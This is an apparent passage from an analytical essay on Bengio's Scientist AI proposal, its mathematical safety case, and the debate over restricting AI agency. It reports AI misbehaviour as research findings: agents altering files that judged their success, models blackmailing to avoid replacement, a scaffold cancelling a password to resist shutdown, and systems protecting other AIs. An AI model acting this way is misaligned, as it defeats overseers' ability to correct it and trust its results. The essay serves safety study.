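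In his account, models first learn goals by imitation. People who write usually want something, so a model that learns their patterns of writing also learns patterns of pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then adds goals by rewarding models for reasoning their way to answers that trainers can check, completing tasks with tools, and behaving in ways that human raters like. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Larger models trained for longer become better at finding actions that would have earned rewards during training.

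Bengio attributes different kinds of misbehaviour to different parts of this process.

- He traces flattery to rewards for human approval, because people often rate what they want to hear above what is true.
- Self-preservation, such as resisting replacement by a newer model, could have two causes. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal that reinforcement learning instils, and stories about survival are also common in the text that models imitate.
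- Agents cooperate with one another because communicating helps them when their goals overlap.
- Cheating follows from rewarding a measurable stand-in for what developers want. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), he cites a forensic analysis of the Hugging Face incident, which found that agents had discovered how to change files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded.

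Bengio presents these as hypotheses, and he didn't run experiments to separate the causes. Flattery and tampering with a test fit reinforcement learning better than the other cause, since both improve a score by changing whatever determines it. A model trained only to predict fixed text couldn't improve its score this way. It could still write a flattering letter when that was the most likely continuation, but it would have no general tendency to flatter the person asking.

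It is harder to tell which kind of training produces self-preservation. If Anthropic is right that its models' blackmail came mainly from their original training on text, a developer who avoided reinforcement learning could still get a model that resists being switched off whenever it plays an AI character in a story where that seems natural. The goal would belong to the character and would probably disappear if the prompt changed, so it would be easier to manage than a goal that persisted from one question to the next.

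Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as AI grows more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. He has a stake in blaming current training methods, because he leads a project that offers an alternative. If he is right, giving up reinforcement learning would not be enough, because models would still learn by imitation. His proposed predictor would therefore treat what people write as claims, not as text to imitate.

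## Does ignoring consequences in training keep a predictor harmless?

If models pick up goals by imitating people and by earning rewards for results, a developer could try to keep both out of training. Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument in July 2026. They want a predictor that can forecast what agents will do, and what its own answers will cause, without choosing any answer for its effects. LawZero announced the work as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but the researchers call their arguments "semi-formal" because these combine theorems with assumptions that have only informal support.

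### Learning facts from what people claim

A finance ministry's predictor would learn from records such as "this analyst said in March that the bank was sound". Bengio and colleagues want it to learn about the bank as well as the analyst, so they require the Explainer, the component that proposes hypotheses, to propose "X is true" whenever somebody in the data claims X. The predictor gives that hypothesis a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the hypothesis helps account for all the records.

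Suppose the ministry thinks a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that analysts call 90 per cent of sound banks sound, but also 60 per cent of unsound ones. One analyst's praise raises the chance that the bank is sound to 60 per cent. Twelve analysts who reached that view independently would raise it to about 99 per cent, but if eleven copied the first, the chance should stay at 60 per cent. A model trained to continue text would mainly learn that people call this bank sound. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, gives the example of an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would start to repeat the claim, while LawZero's predictor would only learn more about the people who make it.

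Bengio and colleagues expect the same rule to keep their predictor from adopting other people's goals. An ordinary model trained on a fraudster's letters learns to write like a fraudster, whereas their predictor would learn that a fraudster wrote the letters and search for facts that explain why. Imitation might also explain behaviour that serves no user, such as *AI Safety*'s example of AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

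Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the training data would consist of claims. The predictor might treat "the bank is sound" as short for "experts would call the bank sound", and then it would report expert opinion as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the plain meaning, because one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts more briefly than a separate explanation for each speaker. They treat this as an assumption that developers should test, for example by asking the same question in different words and comparing the answers.

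The program that labels the data is unfinished. Bengio and colleagues plan to start training from a randomly initialised network, because their safety argument covers only predictors trained entirely on labelled data. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be cheaper, but it could provide only indirect evidence.

### What training may reward

The training target is *P*ₙ, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The training objective, *J*, measures how far the predictor's answers are from *P*ₙ and equals zero only if they all match. Developers may penalise a forecast of a bank run for differing from *P*ₙ, but never for causing the run.

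Developers may still train the predictor on questions about consequences, such as how likely a bank run would be if the ministry published a forecast of 35 per cent. They may also record what happens after release and add those records to later training data. But they must not choose between predictors based on what happened after release.

Some critics worry about later training, because a predictor that influences the world also influences what its successor learns. Recording the published forecasts along with the events reduces this problem. The successor could then learn that the bank run followed the publication of a 99 per cent forecast, instead of concluding that the bank had always been doomed. The problem would return if developers decided whether to keep using the method based on how well earlier predictors had done.

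Bengio and colleagues also define neutrality mathematically. They consider ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the probabilities that held before the predictor saw any data. If σ is such a swap, a predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant when

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every question on which both sides make sense. For example, if a fair coin will decide between two outcomes tomorrow, a neutral predictor must treat them alike. The ideal probabilities *P*ₙ always meet this condition, because they depend only on the starting assumptions and past data, and a swap changes neither. A real predictor will almost certainly fail it early in training because its errors are lopsided. The researchers therefore apply the condition to training itself: if they swapped the futures, each training step would have to be just as likely to lead to the swapped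 version of the same predictor.

### A random walk that forecasts can push

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step right or left each turn. Before each move, a system publishes the chance that the counter will go right, and this forecast influences the move. A forecast between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the true chance, while a lower one makes the true chance 25 per cent and a higher one makes it 75. Every forecast within that range is correct, so accuracy alone does not show whether a forecaster is honest or is choosing its forecasts to steer the counter.

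Suppose a forecaster steers the counter towards +5 by publishing 75 per cent whenever the counter is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. Left and right are mirror images here, so invariance requires the forecasts at opposite positions to add up to 100 per cent. The forecast at position 0 must therefore be 50 per cent.

| What the forecaster does | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at +3 | Does it meet the condition? |
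|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers back to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steers to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards 0 satisfies invariance, and the same arithmetic allows the forecaster in the last row. Invariance stops a predictor from favouring one mirror image over the other, but the predictor can still favour a place that is its own mirror image, or a pair of mirror images over everywhere else. Only the objective, which pulls the predictor towards *P*ₙ, works against this kind of steering.

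The protection is stronger when more outcomes are interchangeable. In another version, the counter moves around a ring from a starting position drawn at random after the predictor's release. Every position is then equivalent, so an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

Real outcomes are rarely so symmetrical. "The bank fails" has no obvious mirror image, and if nobody can describe one in a question, the condition doesn't constrain how the predictor treats the failure. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many such mirror images ordinary language can express. They call this a "critical caveat" but don't analyse it.

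They also acknowledge that invariance is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, because an inspector would have to find a swap that affects the outcomes in question. Inspecting the training method would be easier, since a reward for causing particular events would be visible in the code. They argue that any such reward breaks the mathematical condition, but have not worked out exactly how the condition relates to a simple ban on rewarding consequences.

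### Choosing between two accurate forecasts

Honesty can't always determine which forecast to publish, as in the earlier example of a bank for which forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent would both be accurate. Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to the scaffold. The predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the ministry published 10 per cent, 35 per cent, 99 per cent and so on, treating each as a separate question. The scaffold finds the forecasts that would be correct once published, then chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer less harm, the scaffold publishes 10 per cent.

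When no forecast would be correct, the scaffold can choose one with the smallest error. Suppose again that the government rescues a bank if the published chance of failure reaches 30 per cent, and that the rescue cuts the true chance from 60 to 5 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would be wrong by 25 points, and one just below 30 would be wrong by about 30 points. The scaffold would therefore publish 30 per cent, even though the predictor's estimate given that forecast is 5 per cent.

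Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested in March that the system could choose between self-consistent forecasts without considering their consequences, for example by picking the one that "commits the least about the future". If forecasts of 2 and 40 per cent would both be correct, this rule picks 40, because it leaves the outcome more uncertain, while a rule that prefers less harm picks 2. Developers using the first rule don't have to decide which outcomes are bad, but in this case it makes a run twenty times as likely as the second rule would. Under the July proposal, people have to define harm.

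Either rule works only if the predictor can predict how people would react to each forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Records from before the predictor's release contain no examples of anyone reacting to it, and depositors may trust it more than they trusted earlier forecasters. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and training on the results. That would teach the predictor that its forecasts can have effects, but it might not teach it how depositors behave when frightened.

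### How the guardrail limits harm

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a named harm by the threshold α or more. Because this limit applies to each answer separately, it allows many answers that each raise the log-odds by less than α.

If the chance of a financial collapse starts at 0.1 per cent and α is 1, ten answers could each raise the log-odds by 0.9 without triggering the guardrail. If their effects add up, the chance would reach about 89 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They don't prove that the limit on single answers keeps the total below A_safe, but they suggest dividing a fixed budget among the answers. If A_safe were 1 and each of the ten answers could use a tenth of it, the chance would rise to at most about 0.27 per cent.

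The guardrail also relies on silence being the safe choice. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a dam will break, and publishing the forecast would save lives but might also start a run on the local bank. If the ministry has named only bank runs as a harm, the guardrail could withhold the warning. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

Somebody must therefore choose which harms to name. The researchers think that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They believe an imperfect definition is enough here because the scaffold uses it only to block answers, and training never rewards the predictor for satisfying it.

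### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than A_safe even with the guardrail in place. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, such a predictor would usually have to keep underestimating the harm. Their theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

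They group all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss (the value of *J*), so the predictors in each band give answers about equally far from *P*ₙ. Then they define two quantities.

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous share within any band.

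After training, no band can have a dangerous share above *C* × *R*. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed *C* × *R* either. The table shows the bound for an invented value of *R*, one in a billion.

| Factor by which training raises the share (*C*) | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
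| 100 million | 10% |
| 1 billion or more | No limit |

The theorem is therefore useful only if dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't make them much more common. Nobody can directly calculate how rare they are or how much more common training makes them, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

Their argument that *R* is small concerns harms that require many errors. In one example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy people. Suppose the damage requires the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each person, and 1 per cent of predictors would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

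However, errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it overlook all harm from flattery, at least one in a million would be dangerous, no matter how many bad replies the harm required. Bengio and colleagues present the independence calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

The researchers also offer a geometric argument, which treats a predictor's total error as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question it could answer. A dangerous predictor's arrow must lean strongly towards the few dimensions that matter for the harm. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, they contain on average 1 per cent of the arrow's squared length. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that they contain at least 10 per cent is below one in 10³¹³, and a real predictor would have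 far more dimensions. But a network's errors don't point in random directions. The researchers note that their estimate weakens if dangerous errors lie in directions where networks can vary freely without raising their loss.

A more detailed version of the bound combines these considerations. Within a band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

exp(*K* + *M* + ln *N* − *S*)

in simplified notation. *S* measures how rare dangerous error patterns are if no kind of network is favoured, and *N* is the number of such patterns. *M* measures how far random initialisation favours them, and *K* how far training can home in on them. If *S* is 50 and the other terms add up to 30, the chance is at most about two in a billion. If they add up to 48, the limit is about 14 per cent. Bengio and colleagues expect *S* to grow with the enormous number of possible questions, and the other terms to depend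 mainly on the much smaller number of errors the harm requires.

The argument that *K*, and therefore *C*, is small depends on consequence-invariant training. The training signals contain no information about which predictors cause harm, so training could favour dangerous ones only by accident. But if training favours simple networks, it might favour a network built around one short goal over a more complicated honest one. Bengio and colleagues answer that any dangerous predictor, including one with an inner optimiser, would have to stay accurate and coherent while misjudging harm in a coordinated way, which should be rare and difficult.

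Experiments could test parts of this reasoning. Researchers could train many networks, group those with similar loss, and check whether anything visible in training, such as the size of the parameter updates, predicts which ones behave dangerously. If it did, training might be favouring the dangerous networks. Researchers could also search a loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would prove little, because random networks almost never forecast well and ordinary sampling would therefore provide hardly any examples from the low-loss bands that matter most.

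A simpler result does not depend on *C* being small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach *P*ₙ, and the whole system should become as safe as one that uses *P*ₙ itself. This result requires the guardrail to work adequately when its estimates are ideal, and it does not cover a predictor whose training stops earlier, as all real training does.

The focus on coordinated errors also leaves out harm from a single answer. If one wrong answer could cause a bank run, the predictor would need to misjudge harm only once or twice, and such predictors might not be rare. The theorem would still hold, but the argument that its limit is small would fail.

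### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee is only that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord". Bengio and colleagues list several other limits.

- It doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, even though a mistaken forecast could start a bank run.
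- It considers one predictor at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if ten countries' predictors influenced one another.
- It doesn't fully prove that the predictor's answers reveal everything it knows.
- It sets aside prompts written to trick the system, and data or starting assumptions that somebody has chosen to produce a harmful predictor.

To reduce misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two restrictions on a public version. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. The second restriction would also stop a ministry from asking what a careful expert would do about bank runs, although that is safer than asking for the plan most likely to work. The ministry would have to write its own plans and ask the predictor to judge them.

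The exclusion about what the predictor knows comes from a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model might internally represent that a plan is dangerous and still give an answer that conceals this. Bengio and colleagues address part of the problem with the Explainer, which has to state its reasons in ordinary sentences. The predictor assigns a probability to each reason, and those probabilities determine the final answer. An explanation that only sounded good would therefore tend to make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Some internal knowledge might still be impossible to express in sentences. In his conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie, and that this is enough for safety.

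### Critics of Scientist AI

Some critics think the proposal draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest, though nothing inside it has changed. Defenders reply that agents are dangerous because they choose their outputs to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it. The chess program gives the same ratings whatever its owner does with them, so the owner can lose on purpose by playing the moves it rates lowest.

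The disagreement is then about how likely training is to produce an agent by accident. Defenders expect the risk to be much lower if training rewards accurate answers than if it rewards long-term results in the world. A critic can accept this and still point out that training without rewarding long-term results may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra training could make a model more agentic. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

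*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay written before the July paper, repeats the objection that an honest answer can be a dangerous plan. Bengio's main protection against this is the guardrail, but it would block the answer only if the predictor predicted that releasing it would make a specified harm more likely.

The essay's other main objection is that a system can't learn causes without acting. If withdrawals from a bank and rumours about it always rise together, the records alone may not show which causes the other, but an experiment could. A commenter replies that causes usually come before their effects, and that an AI can learn from how people use causal language. The essayist answers that such a system would only collect causal ideas that humans had already written down, so it wouldn't be a scientist.

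Bengio and colleagues can partly answer this, since people or a scaffold could run experiments and add the results to the data. But Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the predictor itself would not try to settle the question. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it would average their predictions.

The essayist also fears that training on human writing would bring back models that can play malicious characters. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor would treat such characters as part of the world it explains. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious actor, the predictor would assign a high probability to the harm that actor might do, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This reply is reasonable for a fraudster trying to manipulate depositors, but weaker for the schemers in the universal prior argument, who would produce the predicted data themselves.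 A predictor that accepted this explanation of its data would also get its harm estimates from the schemers, so the guardrail might not detect any danger.

A guardrail could also fail because the agent it checks is more capable. Theoretical work in 2025 showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a separate filter with less computing power than the model it guards can't catch every harmful request. A ministry that used a small predictor to supervise a powerful trading agent could therefore miss a harmful trade even if all the predictor's estimates were honest. Using a predictor as capable as the agent would reduce this risk.

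## Does the case against restricting agency depend on expecting goals to appear anyway?

If Bengio and colleagues are right and a finance ministry obtains a predictor that will never have goals of its own, some objections to restricting agency would disappear, but others would be as strong as before. Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse.

- Restriction is not enough, because a system that only answers questions could still help to cause a catastrophe.
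- Restriction will not hold, because somebody will eventually turn the system into an agent whatever the rules say.
- Restriction makes things worse, because the agents that eventually appear will be more dangerous than those people would have built without it.

These claims concern different futures. Restricting agency can be insufficient even if everyone obeys the restriction. The restriction breaks down only if someone disobeys it, and it makes things worse only if it lasts long enough for dangerous abilities to build up before it breaks down.

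These objections also call for different responses. A ministry that thinks restriction isn't enough can add precautions, such as trying each plan at one small bank. If it doubts that restriction will hold, it can spend more on securing the model and enforcing the rules. Only the claim that restriction makes things worse is a reason to reject it even if it had no other drawbacks. The others are reasons to expect little from it, though a rule that achieves little may not justify losing the useful agents it forbids.

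### What each route to harm assumes

The pressure towards a harmful output can come from goals in the model, from optimisation in the question people ask, or from people's choices and market forces. The five routes to harm differ in which of these sources they depend on.

| Route to harm | Goals in the model | Optimisation in the question | Choices by people and markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast causes what it forecasts | Not needed | Not needed | People act on the forecast, and customers may favour forecasters whose forecasts come true |
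| An answer is a dangerous plan | Not needed | Needed, because someone asks for whatever is most likely to work | Someone carries out the plan |
| People connect an oracle to tools | Not needed | Needed, because the scaffold keeps asking which action best serves a goal | Someone wants the system to act, and the rules don't stop them |
| The accurate continuation is one that a dangerous AI would write | Not needed, though the imitated author has goals | Usually needed, because someone asks for work beyond what people could plausibly write | Someone trusts the answer |
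| Goals arise inside the system | Needed | Not needed | Ordinary, careful use is enough |

Four of the five routes would remain open even if training never produced a goal, but the routes differ in how much harm they could do. A system with a goal has a reason to keep pursuing it after people try to correct the system. The hospital's survival model had no goal, so the hospital could simply change it. A sceptic could argue that, without goals, the harm would be no worse than that of ordinary accidents, which people notice and fix.

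This is a reasonable view of a mistaken forecast or a single bad plan, as long as the harm happens slowly. It doesn't work for a bank run that is over within hours, or for a scaffold. The scaffold that cancelled an official's password to avoid a shutdown was resisting correction, even though its goal was only a line of text an employee had typed.

"Goals will appear anyway" can mean that training will put goals in the model, or that people will supply them through questions, prompts and scaffolds. The worst outcomes probably do require a goal somewhere, but it makes little difference to the ministry's savers whether that goal is in the model's weights or in the program around it.

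Language models learned to write fluent plans while showing surprisingly little sign of having goals of their own, which counts against the idea that ability and goals always arrive together. Companies still gave the models goals and tools, and then rewarded them for completing tasks. This is why the belief that goals will appear on their own needs to be separated from the belief that developers will add them.

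### A rough model of the risk

A small calculation shows how much each belief matters. The figures are invented, so they illustrate how the assumptions combine and don't estimate the real danger. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if companies may build agents freely. Under a restriction, the chance depends on five quantities:

- *w*, the chance that somebody turns the system into an agent anyway
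- *A*, the risk of catastrophe if that happens
- *p*, the chance that a system which still only answers questions has goals of its own
- *G*, the risk if it has such goals
- *B*, the risk if it has none, which covers self-fulfilling forecasts, dangerous plans and imitated authors

The total risk is then

*wA* + (1 − *w*)(*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

Let *A* and *G* be 20 per cent, *B* 2 per cent, *w* 50 per cent and *p* 30 per cent. If the system stays an oracle, the risk is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2, or 7.4 per cent. The system is equally likely to stay an oracle or become an agent, so the total risk is 0.5 × 7.4 + 0.5 × 20, or 13.7 per cent. The restriction removes nearly a third of the original 20 per cent risk. The next table varies *w* and *p* and keeps the other figures the same.

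| | *p* = 0% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 10% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 18.4% |
| *w* = 50% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| *w* = 90% | 18.2% | 18.7% | 19.8% |

With these figures, restriction reduces the risk by 18 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*) percentage points. It helps only when the rules hold and the system has no goals, so a high value of either *w* or *p* removes most of the benefit. Only *p* concerns goals in the model. Someone who is certain that *p* is zero but puts *w* at 90 per cent will expect restriction to cut the risk from 20 to 18.2 per cent, and can call it nearly useless without any theory of what happens inside neural networks.

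The value of reducing either quantity also depends on the other. If *w* is 90 per cent, a training method that lowers *p* from 30 per cent to zero reduces the total risk by about half a point. If *w* is 10 per cent, the same method reduces it by almost five points. A safe way to train predictors is therefore nine times as valuable if people can be stopped from turning them into agents.

Setting *G* equal to *A* is pessimistic, because it assumes that a system with its own goals is as dangerous when it can only answer questions as when it can act. Some pessimism is reasonable, since one of the harms Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to catch is a system persuading its operators to disable monitoring, which it could do with words alone. But a system that can only write has fewer ways to cause harm than one that also controls a bank account. If restricting it to answers halves the danger,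 so that *G* is 10 per cent, the risk with *w* at 50 per cent and *p* at 90 per cent falls from 19.1 to 14.6 per cent. Even someone who fully expects goals to appear could therefore favour restriction as containment, much as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did in 2012.

The low value of *B* is optimistic. If ministries routinely ask for the plan most likely to work, and this raises *B* to 15 per cent, the total risk is 15 per cent even when *w* and *p* are both zero. Restricting agency would then achieve little, even if everybody obeyed the restriction and the model had no goals. *B* would fall again if people asked only for forecasts, or for judgements of plans written by human experts.

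Different restrictions also change different quantities. Taking the tools away from an existing chatbot does not change *p*. In Bengio's account of why agents misbehave, models pick up implicit goals from human writing and reinforcement learning, before a company decides whether to connect the model to anything. His own proposal should lower *p* because it changes the training, but it relies on licences, security and law to control *w*. His predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which might lower *G* by making it harder for a system to pursue a strategy over many answers. A scaffold that includes earlier answers in each new question would restore much of that memory.

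The calculation treats *w* and *p* as independent, but they may not be. Strong competition could lead companies both to connect a predictor to tools and to train it on the results, which is the kind of training most likely to produce goals. The calculation also treats many years as a single event, while a real restriction might hold for a decade and then fail.

### Better planners now, more dangerous agents later

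The main argument that restricting agents could do harm is the overhang objection, which is based on the possibility that someone will eventually build an agent anyway. An overhang is an ability that builds up unused and then becomes available all at once. If a law forbids agents but allows predictors, companies will keep improving predictors, which will become better at forecasting and planning. When somebody eventually breaks the law, or a government repeals it, the first agent will have all that planning ability from the start.

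Without the ban, agents would improve gradually alongside predictors. An early agent might stop withdrawals at one small bank, and officials would learn what can go wrong while they could still reverse the damage. A ministry that had banned agents for ten years would lack that experience, and its first agent could be better at planning than anyone who works there.

Improving predictors might also help future agents more than it helps people. Suppose, on an invented scale, that skilled officials plan at a level of 100 and predictors improve from 80 to 110. The officials gain only 10 points, because they could already reach 100 by themselves. An agent made by adding a simple scaffold to the predictor gains all 30, because the scaffold has no planning ability of its own. The argument also applies to some safety research, because making predictors more honest and reliable also makes them more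 useful to whoever builds an agent from them.

In the model, an overhang raises *A*. If agents built after a period of restriction carry a risk of 40 per cent, *w* is 60 per cent and *p* is zero, the total risk is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 2, or 24.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without any restriction. So a restriction can raise the total risk even if the predictor never develops a goal.

This result depends on the restriction failing often and on the later agents being much worse. With *A* at 40 per cent and *p* at zero, restriction does more harm than good only if *w* is above about 47 per cent. If *w* were 30 per cent, the total risk would be 13.4 per cent. With *w* at 60 per cent, *A* would have to exceed 32 per cent for restriction to do more harm than good. The objection is therefore strongest against a weak restriction that nobody expects to last, and a government could respond as easily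 by enforcing the rules better as by abandoning them.

The highest values of *w* and *A* also seem unlikely to occur together. If Branwen is right that systems become much more intelligent by acting, competitors will be under great pressure to break the rules, but a predictor that has never acted will lag behind, so an agent built from it will be a less sudden leap. If Barak is right that nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, the first agent could be extremely capable, but companies will lose less by obeying the rules. Even then, they would have some reason to break them, because customers may want a system that books a flight even if it is no more intelligent than one that recommends it.

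Another reply is that people can use the waiting period to prepare for agents. Ministries could have predictors check plans, estimate harms and look for weaknesses in bank rules. Once agents arrive, predictors could serve as guardrails for them. This would lower *A*, but only if people do the work while the danger still seems remote.

Some who worry about an overhang conclude that developers should build agents sooner and slow down work on planners. But companies currently build agents by further training models that first learned to predict text, so developers can't easily speed up one without the other. The policy also relies on early agents' failures being small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from.

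Since 2023, companies have built agents alongside predictors, which weakens the objection, because a restriction introduced now would not leave people without any experience of agents. But the objection is strengthened by the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have taught people something, as early failures are supposed to. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026) reports that growing public concern about security risks, together with Democratic victories in the American midterm elections, had made safety legislation more likely. A country that had banned agents in 2023 would have avoided the break-in but might not have had that debate.

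### Who disputes which premise

The best-known critics and defenders of restriction disagree about different quantities, so the same evidence should not move all of them.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect *p* to be high for any very capable system. If Soares is right that wanting accompanies ability, restriction helps less just as predictors become good enough to be useful. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger also think that *B* is high for ambitious requests, because a plan for a very hard goal is dangerous whoever carries it out. Showing them that a predictor had no goals would not answer this second concern.

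An experiment could test the half about goals. Researchers could give a capable predictor a scaffold and a long task, then reverse the goal, as in the earlier example of an employee changing "solvent" to "insolvent". If the system worked equally well towards either goal, the goal would have come from the scaffold, as Paul Christiano's reply to Soares suggests. If it consistently steered towards one outcome whatever goal the scaffold set, that would support Soares. He could still say that a result from a modest system shows little about a far more capable one, and a system that recognised the test might hide its preference. But if predictors kept working equally well towards either goal as they became able to do months of work, it would be harder to argue that ability and wanting are the same thing.

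Evan Hubinger and his co-authors take a more favourable view of predictors. They think training might well instil an objective as simple as accurate prediction, which suggests a moderate *p*. Their main worry about prompted predictors is that *B* rises as people ask for more, so they would accept a restriction to predictors only if the work is something people could have produced.

People should become less worried about predictive AI if predictors trained on labelled claims gave the same probabilities for factual claims no matter who seemed to have written the question. Researchers could ask whether a bank is sound, first in the style of a careful economist and then in the style of an AI that wants the bank to fail, and compare the two probabilities. People should become more worried if text predictors began giving a different kind of answer once questions reached some level of difficulty,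 for example by recommending that people hand control to machines. This is easier to test for than hidden goals, because the change would be visible in the answers.

Branwen's argument that agents will replace tools concerns *w* and does not depend on *p*. It would count against the argument if banks and hospitals still required human approval after automatic agents had become cheap and reliable, or if a scaffold around an honest predictor performed as well as an agent that had learned from its own successes and failures. So would restrictions on agents that several competing countries enforced.

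Recent behaviour by AI companies is mixed evidence about *w*. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. So a leading company will accept some delay for safety. But Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If giving up agents would delay a company by a year, few are likely to do it voluntarily. Amodei asked for the American government to have the power to pause development, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

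Bengio largely agrees with Branwen about what the market wants, but he differs from Soares and Yudkowsky about *p*, which he thinks depends on how developers train a system and not on how capable it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that the requirements that make their predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If so, *p* could stay low as the predictor improved. They also argue that a system without agency need not lose to its competitors, because a scaffold or human staff can gather data for the predictor. If developers trained a component to choose which tools to use, they would reward it only for making the predictor's answers more accurate, not for its effects on the world.

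Bengio now plans for agents built from an honest predictor, so his case depends less on a low *w* and more on a low *A*. Suppose *w* is 90 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent. The total risk is 18.4 per cent if these agents are as dangerous as ordinary ones, and 9.4 per cent if building them from a predictor halves the danger. Almost all of the gain comes from the safety of the agent, which is the least supported part of Bengio's case because the July 2026 paper leaves agentic scaffolds to future work.

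Bengio's public requests go beyond restricting agency. In October 2026 he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. In November he told an interviewer, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), that companies, governments and laboratory staff should stop developing ever more capable systems. He thought it most urgent to stop using computing power to train the next generation of models, which he said takes up most of companies' computing resources. He wanted more of that power to go to using existing models for the benefit of society.

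This kind of halt acts on capability, so it would limit *A*, *G* and *B* together. It would apply to all five routes to harm, including the four that don't need goals in the model. It would also prevent a planning overhang, because predictors would stop improving too. A halt that controlled only training runs might still leave a hardware overhang, because companies could stockpile chips during the halt and use them all afterwards.

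Bengio's reasons in the CBS News interview suggest that he doesn't think removing goals from the model would be enough. He said that even if researchers solved alignment, people might use very powerful AI against each other for wealth, power or hatred, and that society wasn't ready for this. He also said that the Hugging Face incident, and before it the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, had made him expect serious trouble sooner. As a result, LawZero had turned to shorter-term work to show that a different way of training doesn't have to lead almost systematically to reward hacking.

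He explained the approach by comparing AI systems to drivers who earn rewards for arriving early on a road with speed detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the cleverest may tamper with the detectors. He would prefer to change what the drivers believe about their situation, so that they behave well even where nobody is checking. In the model's terms, monitoring is meant to reduce the harm done by systems that already have the wrong goals, while his method is meant to reduce *p* itself.

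Experiments on his own training method should change his estimates most. If a search among equally accurate predictors turned up many dangerous ones, his reason for expecting a low *p* would fail. If honest training made models clearly less capable than competing models of the same size, *p* might still be low, but companies would have more reason to use something else, so *w* would rise. And if auditors regularly failed to follow real scaffolds, *A* might be no lower for agents built on his predictor than for ordinary agents.
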